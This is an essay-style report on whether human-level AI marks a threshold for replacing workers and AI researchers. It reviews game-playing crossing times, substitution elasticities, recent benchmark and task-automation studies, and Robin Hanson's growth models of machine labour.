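# Human-level AI as a threshold for replacing workers and AI researchers

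## Three meanings of a human-level threshold

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs as well as competent human professionals on a stated set of tasks. A claim that AI is human-level needs to specify both the tasks and the humans used for comparison. For example, a program that beats every grandmaster at chess may be unable to do accounting. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that AI's abilities are now so uneven that it could meet rival definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) at widely different times.

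AI forecasters have long used human level as a landmark. They usually expect that machines that reach it will take over most paid work or start designing their own successors, and that growth will then depart from its past pace. People disagree about whether human level deserves to be used this way.

AI capability may rise smoothly through human level. Human ability is where evolution happened to stop, under constraints that engineers don't share, so it is hard to see why engineering should stall or leap ahead there. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered whether progress might stall because humans are about as intelligent as any system can be, or because human level is the most that humans can build. He saw little prior reason to believe either.

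Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argued that small differences between human brains tell us little about how hard it is to engineer the step from a dull mind to a brilliant one. She was rejecting the usual argument for a leap, which is that the slowest and sharpest people have nearly identical brains, so the human range must be narrow and AI should cross it quickly. Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one takes an afternoon, but getting from the first home-built car that goes two miles per hour to a working rocket car takes about two centuries, because the broken rocket car already contains nearly all the design work.

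Board games give the cleanest record of machines passing through the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates beginner-level play by a program to 1957, at about 800 on the Elo scale that rates chess players. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the best rating any human had then achieved, so the crossing took about 49 years. By July 2020 the top engine was rated 3558. The top rating rose by roughly 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year afterward, though the first rate is rough because the 1957 figure comes from a diagram with no stated source. Go took more than thirty years from beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Both crossings were slow, but two games can't settle whether general systems would also cross the human range slowly.

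### What the reply claims

People who think human level matters anyway can accept all of this. Their reply is about what AI can replace. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a survey of arguments for sudden progress, puts it this way: "There need not be any threshold in nature". Humans currently do most of the valuable work in the world, so going from slightly worse than them to slightly better could bring a step change in value even if the technology moved by a hair. (AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, lists the argument without accepting it.)

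A second version concerns only one occupation, AI research. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers noted that this recursion could in principle start well below human level, in any system able to design a system better than itself. Humans are only the clearest example of a system that might be able to do so.

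"Human-level threshold" has at least three meanings. A difficulty threshold is a point on the capability scale that is itself unusually hard or easy to cross. A competition threshold is the point at which AI becomes a better or cheaper choice than a human for a given kind of work, so each kind of work has its own. The research-automation threshold is the point at which AI can do all the work of human AI researchers at equal or lower cost.

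Chess shows that a system can cross one of these thresholds without the others. Chess engines met no obvious difficulty threshold at human level, and they do no AI research. But they did cross a competition threshold for the job of finding the best move. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the highest human rating on record, has called AlphaZero his hero. Engines have not crossed a competition threshold for the job of playing in front of an audience. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that chess became more popular than ever after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

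### The argument from chimpanzees

On another view, intelligence itself has a threshold, regardless of the state of the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued for this in *Hard Takeoff* by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two share about 95 per cent of their DNA, yet only humans have science and industry, which suggested to him a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". He called this only a light suggestion. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, restates the case with a comparison to nuclear fission. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more, and runs away if the average is slightly above one, even though the individual collisions are the same. Similarly, human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and that was enough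 to produce an enormous difference in results.

AI Impacts answers that evolution does not appear to have selected for the things humans turned out to be good at. It selected for short-term physical and social success, and it is far from clear that humans are unusually better at that than earlier hominids were. If something had selected for human-like achievement all along, animals with chimp-sized brains would probably have had human-like abilities that were somewhat weaker than ours. Human success may also owe more to groups, through inventions such as language, than to the individual brain. In a written exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo added that culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because no other intelligent species could teach them, whereas humans will be there to do whatever AI cannot yet do.

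This answer seems strong enough to block the inference from apes to AI, but it doesn't rule out a critical point. Even if one exists, we have no reason to put it at the level of today's programmers or lawyers, and *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds lie. A competition threshold, by contrast, is at human level by definition.

### Jumps, steep rises and changes of regime

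"Sudden" is as slippery a word as "human-level". The invented yearly figures below show three patterns that people describe with it.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jump in level | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Fast but continuous rise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Change of growth regime | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 117 | 128 | 141 |

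The top row contains a discontinuity, which AI Impacts defines as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have predicted. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. Here the measure gains one point a year and then ten at once, so the discontinuity is worth ten years. Afterwards the old pace resumes. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology; AI Impacts had verified around five. AI Impacts illustrates the idea with a smaller one, a jump in computer chess in 2007 worth a bit over five years. That jump came a year after engines passed the human record, but the timing is most likely a coincidence, since the best human's rating doesn't affect how hard an engine is to improve.

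In the middle row, the last year adds 32, more than all the earlier years together. This is still not a discontinuity, because the measure doubled every year and anyone who had noticed the doubling would have predicted 64. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the forecaster Tom Davidson's model of takeoff speeds compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to want to ski down. Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend one fits. A straight line through the first two values would predict 7 in year six, which would make 64 a huge jump. AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgement in choosing the trend.

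The bottom row grows at 2 per cent a year up to year three and at 10 per cent from then on. This is a regime change, a lasting change in a growth rate or in what drives growth. In yearly data it can look like a modest jump, since the first fast year brings nearly five years' worth of the old growth. Monthly data would show the difference, because the first fast month adds only 0.8 per cent, whereas a true jump stays the same size however finely one measures. A regime change also has a larger effect in the long run. The jump in the top row leaves the measure permanently nine points above its old trend. After twenty years of the faster growth in the bottom row, the measure would be at about 714, compared with 158 on the old path.

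The feedback Good described belongs with the second and third patterns. AI Impacts notes that each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the feedback would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it might look much like one from the outside.

### Substitutes, complements and elasticities

The reply depends on AI being a substitute, which takes the place of human work, but a new machine may instead be a complement, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Computers have so far complemented human work a good deal. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to compute.

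Economists measure such relations with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If output Y depends on input X as Y = X^a, the elasticity is a. With a = 0.5, one per cent more researchers gives about half a per cent more results, and doubling the researchers gives about 1.41 times the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no added people or computers. Arguments over whether this could happen depend on the size of a few elasticities.

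The elasticity of substitution is a different quantity that measures how easily one input can replace another. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, follows the standard convention that AI and labour are substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one. If they are complements, cheaper AI raises the demand for workers.

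Some arithmetic shows why the dividing line matters. Take a product that requires two tasks. Humans supply one unit of the second task, AI supplies A units of the first, and output is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−ρ). At A = 1, output is 1 whatever the elasticity. Now raise A to 1,000. With an elasticity of 2, output climbs to about 266. With an elasticity of 0.5 it climbs to just under 2, and no further increase in A will ever take it past 2. The human task has become a bottleneck task, one that limits the speed of the whole process. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who model automation, call the low-elasticity case one of "weak links".

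Much of the reply's force comes from that ceiling. Suppose AI becomes able to do the second task as well as a human does, and splits its 1,000 units of effort evenly between the two. Output goes from 2 to 500, though only one ability has changed. But the example makes the reply look stronger than it is. If AI could do the second task at just a tenth of human efficiency, the best split of its effort would already bring output to about 117. In proportional terms, most of the gain would come before AI matched a human at the task, and if AI's efficiency there rose gradually from nothing, output would rise gradually too. The arithmetic supports the claim that removing a bottleneck can have large effects, but not that those effects arrive exactly at human level.

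Work is automatable when AI could do it at equal cost, and automated when AI actually does it. Cunningham and colleagues write that, in AI research, "automatability does not imply automation", since slow adoption or regulation may keep humans in their jobs. The research-automation threshold concerns what AI can do, so a laboratory could cross it while still employing all its staff.

### Where an abrupt change could appear

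An abrupt change might appear in capability (what AI systems can do), research speed (how fast AI improves), economic output or employment. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy uses. If AI becomes superb at optimising training code but improves slowly at everything else, AI research can accelerate while economic growth barely changes. They call this clean division a strong simplification, since skill at easily checked tasks would also spread to mathematics and to programming in general. Faster research might not bring faster gains in capability either, because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

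Output can surge without a jump in capability, for example when a bottleneck is removed. The sharpest divergence may be between employment and output, right at the competition threshold. If a firm replaces its whole staff with AI that does the same work for one per cent less, every job there disappears, output stays the same, and the firm saves one per cent of its wage bill.

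## Does overtaking humans bring a sudden jump in value?

AI that saves only one per cent on wages could cross a competition threshold without creating much value. People who expect a sudden jump in value at human level rely on three premises. The first is that humans do most of the valuable work in the economy. The second is that buyers of work choose whichever worker, human or machine, is better or cheaper. The third is that, for a great deal of work, buyers would switch to machines at nearly the same level of machine ability. A small improvement near parity, the point where a buyer is indifferent between human and machine, would then shift a large amount of work to machines at once.

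AI Impacts treats the argument that AI will jump in value when it overtakes humans as a special case of a broader argument about payoff thresholds. Smooth progress in a technology can bring a sudden change in its value, as when gradually improving boats can first reach the next island. The broader argument gives no reason to expect such a threshold near human-level AI. Competition with humans would be a reason, since technologies seldom overtake anything as widespread and important as human labour. AI Impacts rates both arguments as weak.

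The first premise is the safest. The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and that much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a few per cent of a rich economy, so a revolution in any one of them would add little to the total. The second premise is roughly true, though buyers can take years to act on it. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

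### The sea and the plateau

Hanson compared the tasks in an economy to land rising out of a sea. The higher the ground, the greater the human advantage, with gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing near the top. Machines already do the tasks under water, and humans and machines are equally good at those along the shore. When machines get cheaper or smarter, the sea rises and the shore moves inland. Machines then take over the newly flooded tasks and raise the value of doing the remaining ones well. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised that of car designers.

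Each small rise in the water floods a similar amount of land on an even slope, but the sea can rise for years without covering any of a wide, flat plateau, and then one more small rise covers nearly all of it. Hanson thought that growth would speed up sharply at that point, and he also set out this claim in a formal growth model.

Hanson expected a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were whole-brain emulations, which are computer models copied from scans of particular human brains. An emulation would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, so it would reach parity with humans on most tasks at about the same time. Today's AI wasn't copied from a brain, so anyone who expects a plateau now needs a different reason.

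J. Storrs Hall, replying to Hanson for the Foresight Institute, doubted that the plateau is flat. He wrote that human capability ranges from that of a household servant to that of rocket scientists and AI researchers, and that machines would need at least a decade, maybe two, to get through that range. He also pointed out that computing gets cheaper much faster than robot bodies do, so machines might replace white-collar workers while manual workers were still cheaper than robots. His second point has held up well so far. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI compares with human experts, cites a 2026 figure that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

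### A hundred tasks

A toy economy shows how much depends on whether AI reaches cost parity with humans on tasks gradually or on many at once. It has 100 tasks, and a human does each of them for $100 a month. The cost of having AI do any given task to the same standard falls by 2 per cent every month, and buyers switch as soon as AI costs no more than the human. In the spread-out version, one task reaches parity every month for 100 months. In the bunched version, 80 tasks reach parity together in month 51, and the other 20 reach it at a rate of one every five months.

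| Month | 25 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 63 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks done by AI, spread out | 25 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 63 | 100 |
| Tasks done by AI, bunched | 5 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| Monthly saving, spread out | $517 | $1,821 | $1,884 | $1,949 | $2,700 | $5,663 |
| Monthly saving, bunched | $87 | $338 | $351 | $524 | $2,234 | $6,124 |

AI improves at the same steady pace in both versions. With bunching, the number of tasks done by AI jumps from 10 to 90 in month 51, so employment changes suddenly. The monthly saving doesn't jump, because in that month AI costs exactly as much as the labour it replaces on those 80 tasks. But the saving does start to grow faster, from about $13 a month before month 51 to about $173 a month just afterwards.

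This result depends on cost being what held AI back. Suppose instead that AI always cost $1 a task, but its work on the 80 bunched tasks was too poor to use until month 51. Those tasks would save buyers $7,920 in that one month, which is a sudden jump in value. Language models look closer to this case, because running one usually costs far less than the worker's time. Margondai and colleagues mention a widely repeated claim that models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. They object that the comparison includes only the cost of running the model, not the substantial costs of specifying the work, checking it and fitting it into everything else.

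A sudden jump in value therefore requires both that tasks be bunched together and that AI's work be nearly worthless until just before parity. The second condition often isn't met, because the previous system was usually only slightly worse and people were already using it. AI Impacts makes a similar point about copying. The owner of a good AI system can cheaply run many copies, but this need not produce a jump if each copy replaces a system that was only slightly worse. For example, a new audio player spreads to many machines but replaces a slightly inferior player on each.

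### Paying for the threshold in advance

If developers can see a valuable threshold coming, they will spend heavily to reach it, and the spending may absorb much of the gain. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Makers whose guns fire at 100 metres a second will work on the faster gun until they can produce it for just under a hundred times the cost. Buyers then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed jumps but value for money hardly does. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they brought a leap in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious leap in cost-effectiveness.

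AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and says it doesn't know how well supported it is. The argument probably applies only partly to AI. Each faster gun costs more to make, whereas much of the cost of an AI system goes into producing the first copy. After that, competition between developers may push the price down towards the cost of running the system. Buyers would then receive the jump in value, and investors would have paid for it. The argument is also hard to reconcile with smooth progress, since a burst of spending to cross the threshold would make the technology itself improve faster there, just as the gun makers skip from 100 metres a second to 500.

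### How wide is the human range?

AI Impacts' first objection to the competition argument is that people differ in skill, so there is no single human level to overtake. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has argued that the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side on the full scale of minds. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that the range is wide, even among people good enough to be in the same field. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley reported that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. Programmers may differ by as much, though this is disputed. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100.

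However, a tenfold range in output doesn't necessarily make some workers harder for AI to undercut than others. If the slow worker earns a tenth of the fast worker's pay, the two cost the same per unit of output, and a machine that undercuts one also undercuts the other. Differences in skill spread out the switch to AI only where quantity can't make up for quality. Ten mediocre mathematicians may never find the proof that one brilliant mathematician finds, so AI has to be more capable to compete with the brilliant one.

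AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the draughts crossing at about 38 years, ending in 1994. In the video game StarCraft, AI went from beginner to high professional level in about 21 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). Outside games, automated systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images, started just below expert level and still took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

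ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is the fast exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person at classifying images, but only three more to match a trained one. This long approach and short crossing fit Yudkowsky's picture. Chess was the reverse, since the first complete chess program may already have played at beginner level. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) asked how to reconcile the common-sense appeal of Yudkowsky's argument with Grace's data on games. Both kinds of crossing happen, so it seems unwise to infer a general rule from either.

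General-purpose models have reached expert level much faster than the game programs did. Margondai and colleagues conclude that recent models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. In late 2023, experts who had or were pursuing doctorates scored 65 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best model scored 39 per cent. Models passed the experts about a year later. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard. Human experts had first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems ran for days. A year later, another DeepMind system reached gold with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

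*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to put the whole human range on one scale. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had combined many benchmarks into a single capability score for AI models, and the Lab added groups of people as though they were models. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the trend line for leading models passed average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024 and domain experts in May 2025. If the trend continues, the line will reach top performers in October 2027. In mathematics, AI has already reached that level ahead of the projected date. The recent advances listed in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) include a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis from November 2026.

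On this evidence, AI goes from average to top human performance in about five years or less, which is faster than Hall expected but not a sudden jump. However, the Lab removed 8 of 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people and hard for AI, and when it put them back, average humans ranked above domain experts. It also had only two to four scores for most of its human groups. One reader objected that average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable, and the Lab agreed that scoring like an expert on closed-ended questions doesn't mean AI can replace one. So crossing a human benchmark score is weak evidence of crossing a competition threshold.

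### Uneven skills

AI Impacts argues that even competing with one particular person needn't involve a threshold, because a job contains many tasks and the gap between human and machine differs for each. An employer who can divide up the work will give it to machines one task at a time. A threshold appears when something forces a choice between hiring the person and using the machine.

Such a choice could produce a different kind of jump. To replace a worker outright, a system has to be good enough at every skill the job needs. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, it will be better than the worker at most of the others. AI Impacts gives the example that by the time self-driving cars are safe enough in all circumstances, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling might suddenly get safer when the cars become common.

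AI Impacts replies that, by this argument, a sudden jump should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet such replacements are common and large jumps are rare. People can also use many of a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers do with computer navigation. This doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't make use of the speed of a computer that is fast but can't drive safely.

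Kelly and colleagues at Google measured how unevenly current AI performs on simple questions. They wrote 544 questions, many about pictures, in 136 groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its lead question without tools, then put every question to 18 models six times.

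Questions that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders of difficulty. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, and mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers.

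In Hanson's terms this is rugged land, which counts against a plateau. But a plateau could also arise if many jobs require the same skill that AI lacks. If unreliable vision were all that kept AI out of a thousand different jobs, AI would reach parity in all of them when its vision became good enough. AI could also gain a missing skill quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, even though overall performance was rising steadily. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

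### Getting it right every time

Reliability is plausibly a skill that AI still needs before it can do many jobs. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated each model's chance of answering a whole group of questions correctly four times, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The average for the same five models was 85.8 per cent. Small differences between models on single tries became much larger on this consistency measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency.

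A smooth improvement in reliability can bring a steep rise in usefulness. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, a worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job correctly 37 per cent of the time. A worker who gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes it correctly 90 per cent of the time. An employer might find only the second worker worth hiring.

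Real errors are not independent, though, which softens the effect. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong 2.2 per cent of the time. If its mistakes had been random, it would have had about a 70 per cent chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. The actual figure was 92.4 per cent, because it failed the same few questions nearly every time. Predictable failures are easier for an employer to handle than random ones, because the employer can keep those tasks for people instead of having someone check everything.

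The results also don't show that people are more dependable. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the lead questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and Kelly and colleagues did not test whether the same person would get 16 in a row. They also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the test identifies weak spots but doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

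### Waves or tides across ordinary work

The most direct evidence on whether AI overtakes humans suddenly or gradually comes from actual work tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT FutureTech group, contrasts two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, while in a rising tide it improves gradually across a broad set at once.

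Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select tasks that a language model could shorten by at least 10 per cent. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each task. The data so far cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models attempted each example, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the results from 1 to 9 without being told that they came from AI, and reported how long the task would take a person. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

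Over all models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 per cent matched an average worker, and 27 per cent were better than an average worker's. Success depended only weakly on how long a task takes people. When a task was ten times longer, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which would lower a 60 per cent success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. The fitted curve falls from about 70 per cent for a five-minute task to about 54 per cent for a 24-hour task.

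METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found a much steeper curve for software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated it from METR's data and got a slope of −1.08. With that slope and the same success rate in the middle, the success rate would be about 89 per cent for a five-minute task and about 36 per cent for a 24-hour task. Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference, including errors in the reported task times, and think the most likely is that METR's tasks are more deterministic. The slope isn't always steep in METR's own work either. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) excludes benchmarks from its main analysis if success on them depends too weakly on how long people need.

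Progress over time was also gradual. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. If the trend continues, most tasks in the sample will reach success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly on a set of tasks to outperforming workers on them within a year.

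That is reassuring about any one task, but it is not evidence against a plateau. A flat curve is close to what a plateau would look like, because tasks of very different lengths are at nearly the same height. The study's figures imply that the log-odds of success for leading models rise by about 0.36 a year, and the gap between five-minute and 24-hour tasks is about 0.66. If every employer required the same success rate, whether 80 per cent or 95, the 24-hour tasks would qualify less than two years after the five-minute ones. With METR's steeper slope and the same yearly progress, the delay would be more than seven years. The gap between job families is small too. Legal work had the lowest success rate, 49.8 per cent, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69 per cent, a difference equal to a little over two years of progress.

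AI improves gradually, but its ability is very similar across tasks. How abruptly work would switch from humans to AI then depends on how much employers' standards differ. A firm that wants rough marketing copy can tolerate failures that a hospital can't, and widely varying standards would make the switch more gradual even if AI were equally good at everything.

Average success rates may also hide differences between tasks. A 60 per cent success rate could mean that AI has a 60 per cent chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on 60 per cent of them and always fails on the rest. Mertens and colleagues collected only one or two examples of each task, so it is hard to tell from their averages which is true. Humanity's First Exam found a mix of the two, with about half of the models' shortfall in consistency coming from questions they got wrong every time and the other half from questions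 they got right on only some tries.

The sample also leaves out physical work and anything that depends on opening files or dealing repeatedly with other people, and it limits answers to 700 words. Its newest models date from August 2025, so the data can't show whether progress has slowed or sped up since then. Mertens and colleagues regard their projection for 2030 as an upper bound, since computing power may not keep growing as it has.

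At least nine in ten answers scored 4 or higher, which means a worker could use them after some editing. The selection of tasks partly guaranteed this result, since a task qualified only if a language model seemed likely to save time on it. For such tasks, though, much of AI's value arrives while a person is still correcting its output, well before it can do the task alone.

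## Growth models in which machines replace workers

Even without a sudden jump when machines overtake people at work, the economy may grow faster from then on. People take some twenty years to raise and educate, while factories could turn out machine workers about as fast as customers ordered them. Writing in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. He gave two other reasons to expect faster growth. Computing gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows, so a workforce made of computers would too. People also improve a technology faster when more of them use and study it, so a faster-growing economy would speed up progress in computing. For all this to happen, machines would only need to be about as good as people at most important mental work.

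### Hanson's model

The formal version is older. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper from 2001, started from a standard growth model in which output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

Here L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital (including education) and A is the general level of technology. The exponents α, β and γ are elasticities, which Hanson set at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. Since these add up to 0.77, doubling every input multiplies output by about 1.7. Hanson chose these diminishing returns so that the model wouldn't produce runaway growth too easily.

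Ordinary computers complement human workers in this equation. To allow for machines that replace workers, Hanson wrote labour as L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can do the same work. At first U is zero, because such machines cost too much.

A firm starts buying machine workers when a year of a machine's work is worth as much as the machine costs to own for a year. That cost is the interest on the purchase price plus the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. Suppose a machine does the work of a person who earns $50,000 a year, interest is 10 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. Owning the machine then costs about 45 per cent of its price each year, so the firm buys once the price drops to about $112,000. If computer prices were steady, the firm would pay up to $500,000, so falling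 prices give it a reason to wait even though they eventually make the machine affordable.

The growth rate, g, is the growth of each input weighted by its exponent, plus the growth of general technology, a. When growth is steady, ordinary capital grows as fast as output. Computers grow faster, at g + p, where p is the rate at which their price falls, because the same money buys more of them each year. Human labour grows only as fast as the population, h. Before machine workers arrive, therefore,

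g = a + αh + βg + γ(g + p), or g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Hanson assumed that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and computer prices halve every two years. The growth rate is then about 0.0207 divided by 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year. At that rate the economy doubles every 16 years, much as the world economy has done.

Once firms buy machine workers, labour also grows at g + p. The human population drops out of the equation and labour's exponent joins that of computers:

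g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ) = 0.1036 / 0.23 = 45 per cent.

In the model, the economy now doubles every 18 months. Growth rates here are continuous, so output would be 57 per cent higher after one year. In this report's terms, this tenfold increase in the growth rate is a change of growth regime.

The numerator has grown fivefold, because cheaper computers now help with labour's part of production as well as their own. The denominator has halved, because investors can now add to labour as they add to other capital. But if computers stopped getting cheaper on the day of the switch, growth would still be 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3 per cent. So the whole acceleration in Hanson's main example depends on computer prices continuing to halve every two years. The result is also sensitive to the exponents. Raising them by a fifth, and slowing general technological progress to keep the starting growth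 rate the same, cuts the new doubling time to less than six months.

Humans might keep some jobs because customers value being served by a real person. If those jobs leave human labour with an exponent of 0.05, the new regime still occurs, but growth is slower, at 31 per cent a year with a doubling time of 27 months.

The reserve makes far more difference to wages. Before the switch, wages rise about 2.8 per cent a year, in line with output per head. Afterwards a person can't earn more than an equally good machine, so wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. They could drop below what people need to live on, although people who own a constant fraction of all capital would get rich quickly. But if customers keep paying for human service, wages rise with total output again.

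Hanson expected readers to find 45 per cent growth absurd, so he pointed to earlier increases in the growth rate. His later article roughly estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, that the farming economy doubled every 900 years, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Both changes raised the growth rate by much more than a factor of ten. It is harder to date the next change from so few cases. An earlier projection of his gave a median date of around 2025 for a switch to a doubling time of one to two years, and that date has passed without such a change.

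### A fraction with almost nothing at the bottom

So far technology has improved at a fixed rate. Hanson also tried a version with learning by doing, where it improves with experience. Each doubling of the economy's cumulative output raises general technology by about 17 per cent, and each doubling of cumulative experience with computers cuts their price by about 46 per cent. The growth equation becomes

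g = αh / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ)),

where φ (0.23) and ψ (0.89) measure the strength of the two kinds of learning. Hanson picked these values to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. He then moved a sliver of labour's exponent over to computers.

| Labour's exponent, α | 0.25 | 0.241 | 0.24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.087 | 0.006 | below zero |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 13 months | no steady rate |

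In the middle column, machines have taken over less than 4 per cent of labour's role, and growth is about fifteen times as fast. In the version without learning, the same change cuts the doubling time only from 16 years to 14. In the last column, the equation has no steady solution, and growth keeps accelerating.

The middle column depends on dividing by a number close to zero, so its result is enormous and very sensitive to small adjustments. Rounding φ and ψ to two decimals, for example, gives a doubling time of about 15 months instead of 13. Population growth is the only outside source of growth in this version, and a population growing by 1.5 per cent a year can drive growth of 4.3 per cent only if the denominator is small from the start.

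The figure of 0.241 is therefore not a credible forecast, but the direction of the effect is more reliable. With φ at 0.23, if machines took over the whole of labour's exponent, the denominator would be negative for any positive amount of learning about computers. In the model, growth would almost certainly run away before machines did everything, but the model can't be used to work out how long before. It also gives no reason to expect the tipping point at human level.

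### One job at a time

Hanson's simplest model also makes the artificial assumption that machines become able to do every human job at once, an extreme case of the plateau in the previous section. He replaced this assumption with a continuum of jobs, which puts his picture of the rising sea into equations. In this version, the border between machine jobs and human jobs rises gradually as computers get cheaper, and there is no single date on which machine intelligence is invented.

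The border between human and machine jobs can still move fast. Hanson supposed that the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. For the border to move from the 25th percentile to the 75th, the human wage must triple relative to the cost of a machine. But the move also crowds people into a third as many jobs, which cuts their wage to a third of what it would have been, so output per head must rise ninefold relative to the cost of a machine. If computer prices halve every two years and output per head grows by 22 per cent a year, this takes just under four years.

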